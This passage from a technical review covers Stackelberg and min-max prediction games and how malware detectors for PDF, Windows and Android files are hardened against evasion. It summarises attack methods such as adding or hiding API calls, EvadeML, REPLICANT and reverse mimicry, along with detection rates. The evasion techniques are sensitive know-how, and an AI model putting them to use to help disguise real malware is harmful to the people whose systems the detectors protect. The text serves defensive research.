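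Handina and Mazumdar proved that a learner that already moves first gains nothing from a smaller model class. They also note that more expressive models do not hurt in zero-sum games with a Nash equilibrium, because the order of play does not matter there. These results therefore give no reason to avoid large networks in adversarial training, though a network that gets stuck at a local solution may not benefit from its size.

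A larger model class can also hurt a learner that moves second. In one example, a population shifts its reported data before the learner fits a regression. Adding a feature lowers the learner's loss for any given shift, but leads the population to choose a different shift, and the final loss is higher.

In another of their examples, people object to a classifier's use of certain features and submit random data if it uses them. Suppose there are two labels, and a classifier without those features is wrong 10% of the time. If the protesters supply at least 20% of the data, a classifier that uses the features does worse, because it is wrong on half of the random data. The researchers also built a game with 50 states to show an extreme case. In that game, the learner's reward generally rose as they restricted its policies to be closer to random choice.

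By the general theorem, some restriction helps whenever a change from the Nash equilibrium could lower the learner's cost without raising the other player's. The theorem assumes a strongly monotone game and costs that are jointly convex in both players' actions, which excludes neural networks and even most games with a linear score.

The theorem also needs one more condition, because its proof treats the product of a nonzero matrix and a nonzero vector as nonzero. Suppose the other player chooses two numbers, $a$ and $b$, and the costs are

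$$\theta_L=w^2+(b-1)^2,\qquad \theta_G=(a-w)^2+b^2+w.$$

The other player always replies with $a=w$ and $b=0$, so the learner's cost is $w^2+1$, and no restriction on $w$ can bring it below 1. At the Nash equilibrium, $w=0$, the learner's cost is 1 and the other player's is 0. Both players could do at least as well with $w=a=-0.25$ and $b=0.5$, which would lower the learner's cost to 0.31 and keep the other player's at 0. A restriction helps only if the learner's cost depends on something that the other player changes in response to the learner's model.

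## Tests on malware detectors, 2018 to 2026

Malware detection is a harder test for prediction games than spam filtering, because malware authors have to disguise a program without breaking it. A spammer can add a few strange words to an email and still deliver the advertisement, but a malware author who removes one essential instruction may be left with a program that doesn't run.

### From features back to files

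A detector usually describes a file by a long list of yes-or-no features, such as whether an Android app asks for permission to send text messages. Researchers can change this list directly, in a feature-space attack, or change the program so that its features change too, in a real-file attack. *REPLICANT* (McFadden, Tsingenopoulos and colleagues, 2026) describes the gap between the two as the inverse mapping problem, meaning that a change in the features may not correspond to any change that leaves the program working. An attacker can switch a feature from no to yes by adding code, but switching one from yes to no may mean removing something the malware needs.

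Features also change together. Tong, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Improving Robustness of ML Classifiers against Realizable Evasion Attacks Using Conserved Features*, give the example of a PDF file, which gets larger when an attacker adds an object. The attacker may therefore be unable to both add the object and shrink the file. As with spam, how far the features move is only a rough measure of how much a change hurts the attacker. Inserting many instructions that do nothing moves the features far but leaves the malware working, while deleting a single JavaScript tag can disable it.

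The 2011 Stackelberg solution assumes a squared distance and a sender who can move feature vectors anywhere, so it does not apply to this setting.

### A Stackelberg game for yes-or-no features

In *Evasion-Robust Classification on Binary Domains*, Li and Vorobeychik (2018) designed a Stackelberg game for binary features. They presented it as suitable for malware too, but tested it only on email and handwritten digits.

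The learner commits to a linear filter. Each malicious training example then acts as a separate attacker. In one version of the game, the attacker looks for the cheapest change that gets past the filter, and sends the original if that change exceeds a budget. If $\dot x_i(w)$ is the result, the learner solves

$$\min_w\ \sum_{i:\,y_i=-1}\ell(w^\top x_i,-1)+\sum_{i:\,y_i=+1}\ell\big(w^\top\dot x_i(w),+1\big)+\delta\|w\|_1,$$

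where $\ell$ is the hinge loss and $\|w\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute weights. The game is not zero-sum, because the attacker wants a cheap evasion and not the largest possible loss for the learner. If evasion takes three changes and the attacker can afford only two, the filter meets the original message and can catch it.

Li and Vorobeychik turned this into a mixed-integer linear program. Variables that can only be 0 or 1 record which attack each attacker uses, and linear constraints ensure that this choice is the attacker's best. The program starts with a short list of attacks. After each solution, the algorithm computes the attackers' replies to the new filter, adds them to the list and solves again, until no new attacks appear.

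This approach is called exact, but the tested version solves the full game only approximately. To keep the program manageable, it groups the attackers into 100 clusters, replaces each cluster with its average, and approximates the attackers' replies. Even with these simplifications, it handles only dozens of features.

For larger problems, they proposed iterative retraining. The learner trains a filter, adds each attacker's best evasion to the training data, and repeats until no new evasion appears. The data then include every attacker's best reply to the final filter, so the filter's training loss is at least as large as its loss under attack. It can be much larger because earlier versions of each message stay in the data. If a message has a loss of 0.1 in its original form, 0.2 after an earlier attack and 0.5 after the current best one, it adds 0.8 to the training loss but only 0.5 to the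 loss under attack. The final filter need not be a Stackelberg equilibrium, since each round of training treats the collected attacks as fixed.

In Li and Vorobeychik's tests, the integer program clearly beat ordinary support vector machines and the 2011 Stackelberg filters of Brückner and Scheffer. But the simulated attacker followed Li and Vorobeychik's own model, which favoured their filter. *A General Retraining Framework for Scalable Adversarial Classification* (2016), an earlier account of the retraining method, compares retraining with the integer program on Enron emails described by 30 features. Retraining did nearly as well and was much faster. The paper reports precision, recall and accuracy instead of false-alarm rates. On digits without an attack, the retrained classifiers were never significantly worse than ordinary ones.

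The same paper uses data from an experiment in which people tried to get ten spam and phishing emails past a filter. The participants did less damage than the computed attacks, and training against a model of their behaviour made the filter more robust to the messages they had written.

### Training against added function calls

Al-Dujaili, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Deep Learning for Robust Detection of Binary Encoded Malware*, applied min-max training to Windows programs. They recorded which of 22,761 Windows functions each program calls. To keep the malware working, their attacker can add calls but not remove any, and it leaves harmless programs alone. The learner's loss on a malicious program $x$ is

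$$\max_{\dot x}\ \ell\big(f_w(\dot x),+1\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \dot x_j\in\{0,1\},\ \ \dot x_j\ge x_j\ \text{ for all } j,$$

where $f_w$ is a neural network with three hidden layers. This is a zero-sum game without a transformation cost.

There are too many combinations of calls to check, so Al-Dujaili and colleagues approximated the maximum in four ways. Two methods let each feature take values between 0 and 1, follow the gradient for 50 small steps and then round the results. One rounds at a fixed threshold, and the other at a random threshold for each feature. The remaining two are bit gradient ascent, which can switch on many influential features at each step, and bit coordinate ascent, which changes only one. For comparison, they trained a network with an earlier method by Grosse and co-authors, which raises the network's score for "harmless" instead of its loss.

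They trained on 60% of a set of 38,000 programs and tested on 3,800 malicious and 3,800 harmless ones. The entries are percentages.

| Training | False alarms | Malware missed, no attack | Missed, attack used in training | Missed, worst of five attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 8.2 | 8.1 | – | 99.7 |
| Fixed rounding | 9.6 | 6.4 | 6.4 | 99.2 |
| Random rounding | 11.8 | 5.7 | 5.9 | 35.0 |
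| Bit gradient ascent | 8.2 | 7.6 | 7.6 | 68.4 |
| Bit coordinate ascent | 9.1 | 7.6 | 7.9 | 99.5 |
| Grosse and co-authors | 4.3 | 14.0 | 15.6 | 69.3 |

Every hardened network resists the attack it trained on but does much worse against some other attack. The attacks used in training must therefore have fallen well short of the maximum loss, so none of these networks is close to a solution of the min-max game. The clearest case is bit coordinate ascent, which can add at most 50 calls in 50 steps and succeeds against the ordinary network only 41.7% of the time, compared with 99.7% for each of the other attacks.

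Random rounding produced about four times as many distinct malicious examples as ordinary training, which may explain why it generalised best. But it raised the false alarm rate to 11.8%, far too high for practical use. The Android competition described in *DeepTrust* (2025) excludes any detector that flags more than 1% of harmless apps.

If attackers could only add features, the learner could use a monotonic detector instead of training on attacks. Adding a feature never lowers a monotonic detector's score, so these attackers would have nothing to gain. *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* (2025) uses this idea to construct provably robust detectors.

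### Features the attacker has to keep

Al-Dujaili and colleagues attacked feature vectors rather than actual programs. Tong and colleagues tested whether training in feature space also protects against attacks on real files. They described the contest between detector and attacker as a Stackelberg game and approximated its solution by iterative retraining.

The training data contained 5,586 malicious and 4,476 harmless PDF files. Two of the detectors, SL2013 and Hidost, use a file's structure, meaning which objects it contains and where. Two versions of a third detector, PDFRate, use the file's content, such as keyword counts.

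The main real-file attack was EvadeML, which inserts, deletes and swaps objects at random. It runs each variant in a sandbox, an isolated test environment, to check that the file is still malicious, and develops the most promising variants further. The feature-space attacker instead solves

$$\min_{\dot x}\ f_w(\dot x)+\lambda\|\dot x-x\|^2,$$

where a lower score $f_w$ means a more harmless-looking file. With $\lambda=0.005$ and yes-or-no features, lowering the score by 1 is worth up to 200 changes, so this attacker has a great deal of freedom.

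The next table gives the percentage of 100 malicious test files for which EvadeML failed to evade the detector.

| Detector | Original | Trained on EvadeML | Trained in feature space | Trained in feature space, conserved features fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SL2013 | 16 | 96 | 62 | 87 |
| Hidost | 2 | 98 | 70 | 100 |
| PDFRate, numerical features | 2 | 96 | 100 | – |
| PDFRate, yes-or-no features | 100 | – | 100 | 100 |

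Plain feature-space training was enough for PDFRate but not for the two structural detectors. Tong and colleagues improved this training by identifying conserved features, which an attacker cannot change without disabling the malware. They deleted or replaced each object in a malicious file and checked in the sandbox whether the attack still worked. They found eight conserved features among SL2013's 6,087, including the path to a script that runs when the file opens. The last column shows the result of training against an attacker who cannot change conserved features.

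The eight features would not make a good detector by themselves. EvadeML never evaded a version of SL2013 that used only these features, but that version missed 11% of ordinary malware at a false-alarm rate of 4%.

Tong and colleagues report the other false-alarm results as curves. Plain feature-space training reduced detection at very low false-alarm rates, such as below 1% for Hidost. Holding the conserved features fixed removed much of this loss for SL2013 and the yes-or-no version of PDFRate.

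The next tests used attacks that none of the detectors had trained on. One of them, MalGAN, uses a neural network to choose features to add. It produces feature vectors, but an attacker could add the corresponding objects to a real PDF. Most detectors trained on EvadeML stopped none of MalGAN's attempts, while those trained in feature space with conserved features stopped all of them. Another attack hid keywords by writing them in hexadecimal code. It completely defeated a PDFRate detector that used only conserved features, but the PDFRate detector trained in feature space with those features held fixed still caught 98% of the files.

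Reverse mimicry, which inserts a malicious script into a harmless PDF, evaded most of the detectors trained on EvadeML. Some of its files also evaded the detectors that used only conserved features, because the script was placed where SL2013 and Hidost do not record it. A prediction game defined over features offers little protection against changes that those features do not capture.

### Android detectors and new capabilities

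McFadden and colleagues ran the most extensive recent test, on 224,965 Android apps from 2021 to 2024. Their attackers add code fragments from harmless apps to malware. The REPLICANT attacker learns by trial and error which fragments to add, while an older attack, APG, greedily picks the fragments that contribute most to the detector scoring an app as harmless. In each of 15 rounds, the researchers hardened a detector by training a new attacker against it, adding the altered malware to the training data and retraining the detector. This procedure again only approximates a min-max solution.

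The table shows averages across seven detectors. The attackers could see each hardened detector's confidence scores. The tests used only malware that all the detectors caught in its original form.

| Training | REPLICANT succeeds | APG succeeds | F-measure without attack, first month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | – | – | 0.804 |
| Against REPLICANT | 9.9% | 16.3% | 0.748 |
| Against APG | 62.4% | 35.6% | 0.773 |

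Training against REPLICANT protected the detectors better than training against APG did, even from APG's own attacks, although one of the seven detectors still missed 51% of those. McFadden and colleagues attribute the difference to REPLICANT trying many combinations as it learns, while APG keeps returning to a small set of fragments.

But both attackers drew on the same fragments, so APG was new to these detectors only in how it chose fragments. In another experiment, McFadden and colleagues trained detectors against REPLICANT with half of the fragments. The attacker succeeded 8.7% of the time when it had the same half and 91.3% of the time when it had all the fragments.

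Ordinary changes in apps over time reduced detection performance more than hardening did. Over three years, the F-measure averaged 0.267 for unhardened detectors and 0.295 for those hardened against REPLICANT. Monthly updates with 400 newly labelled apps raised the hardened detectors' average to 0.479, but also raised the success rate of a fixed REPLICANT attacker from 0.1% to 19.4%. Adding new attacks to each update kept the attacker's success rate at 0.6% and gave an F-measure of 0.490. An attacker who adapted to the updated detectors would probably succeed more often.

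McFadden and colleagues simulated each added fragment by applying its known effect on the features. Modifying real apps may be harder. In *DroidBreaker*, Scano, Soi and colleagues (2026) found that transplanting code often produces apps that fail to build or no longer work properly. Earlier studies overestimated their success because they mostly checked only that an app would install and start.

This suggests that simulated attackers are too strong in one respect, but they are also too weak, because add-only models don't let them hide existing features. Scano and colleagues built an attack that can hide existing function calls, permissions and web addresses as well as add new ones, and that compares the app's behaviour before and after the change. It roughly halved the number of detections by commercial scanners on the website VirusTotal. Hiding features can also lower the score that a monotonic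 detector gives an app.

### How much the training attacks have to cover

Tong and colleagues conclude that feature-space models work well once they account for the features malware needs to function. The Windows and Android results suggest a more pessimistic conclusion, that protection largely disappears when an attacker does something not covered in training.

These readings are compatible. Tong and colleagues' feature-space attacker could change nearly every feature in either direction, so it covered much of what the later attacks did. EvadeML produces working files, but its search evidently missed many of the changes that other attacks make. So the range of changes seen in training seems to matter more than whether they came from real files.

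Real-file attacks are hard to produce in bulk. *Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type* (2026) found that correctly labelled adversarial Windows files made detectors harder to evade, but it also reported recurring trouble getting the programs that generate them to run reliably. *Evaluating the robustness of adversarial defenses in malware detection systems* (2025) used only feature-space attacks, partly because they are easier to control.

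A wider range of simulated changes can also make a detector worse, as it did for the free-range support vector machines that labelled everything as spam. Conserved features help because they rule out changes that would break the malware while letting the attacker make others. But they depend on which malware researchers derive them from. Four of SL2013's eight conserved features refer to JavaScript, which 14% of the malicious PDFs did not use. Conserved features may be harder to find on Android because an attacker can sometimes hide a function call from the detector while the app still uses it.
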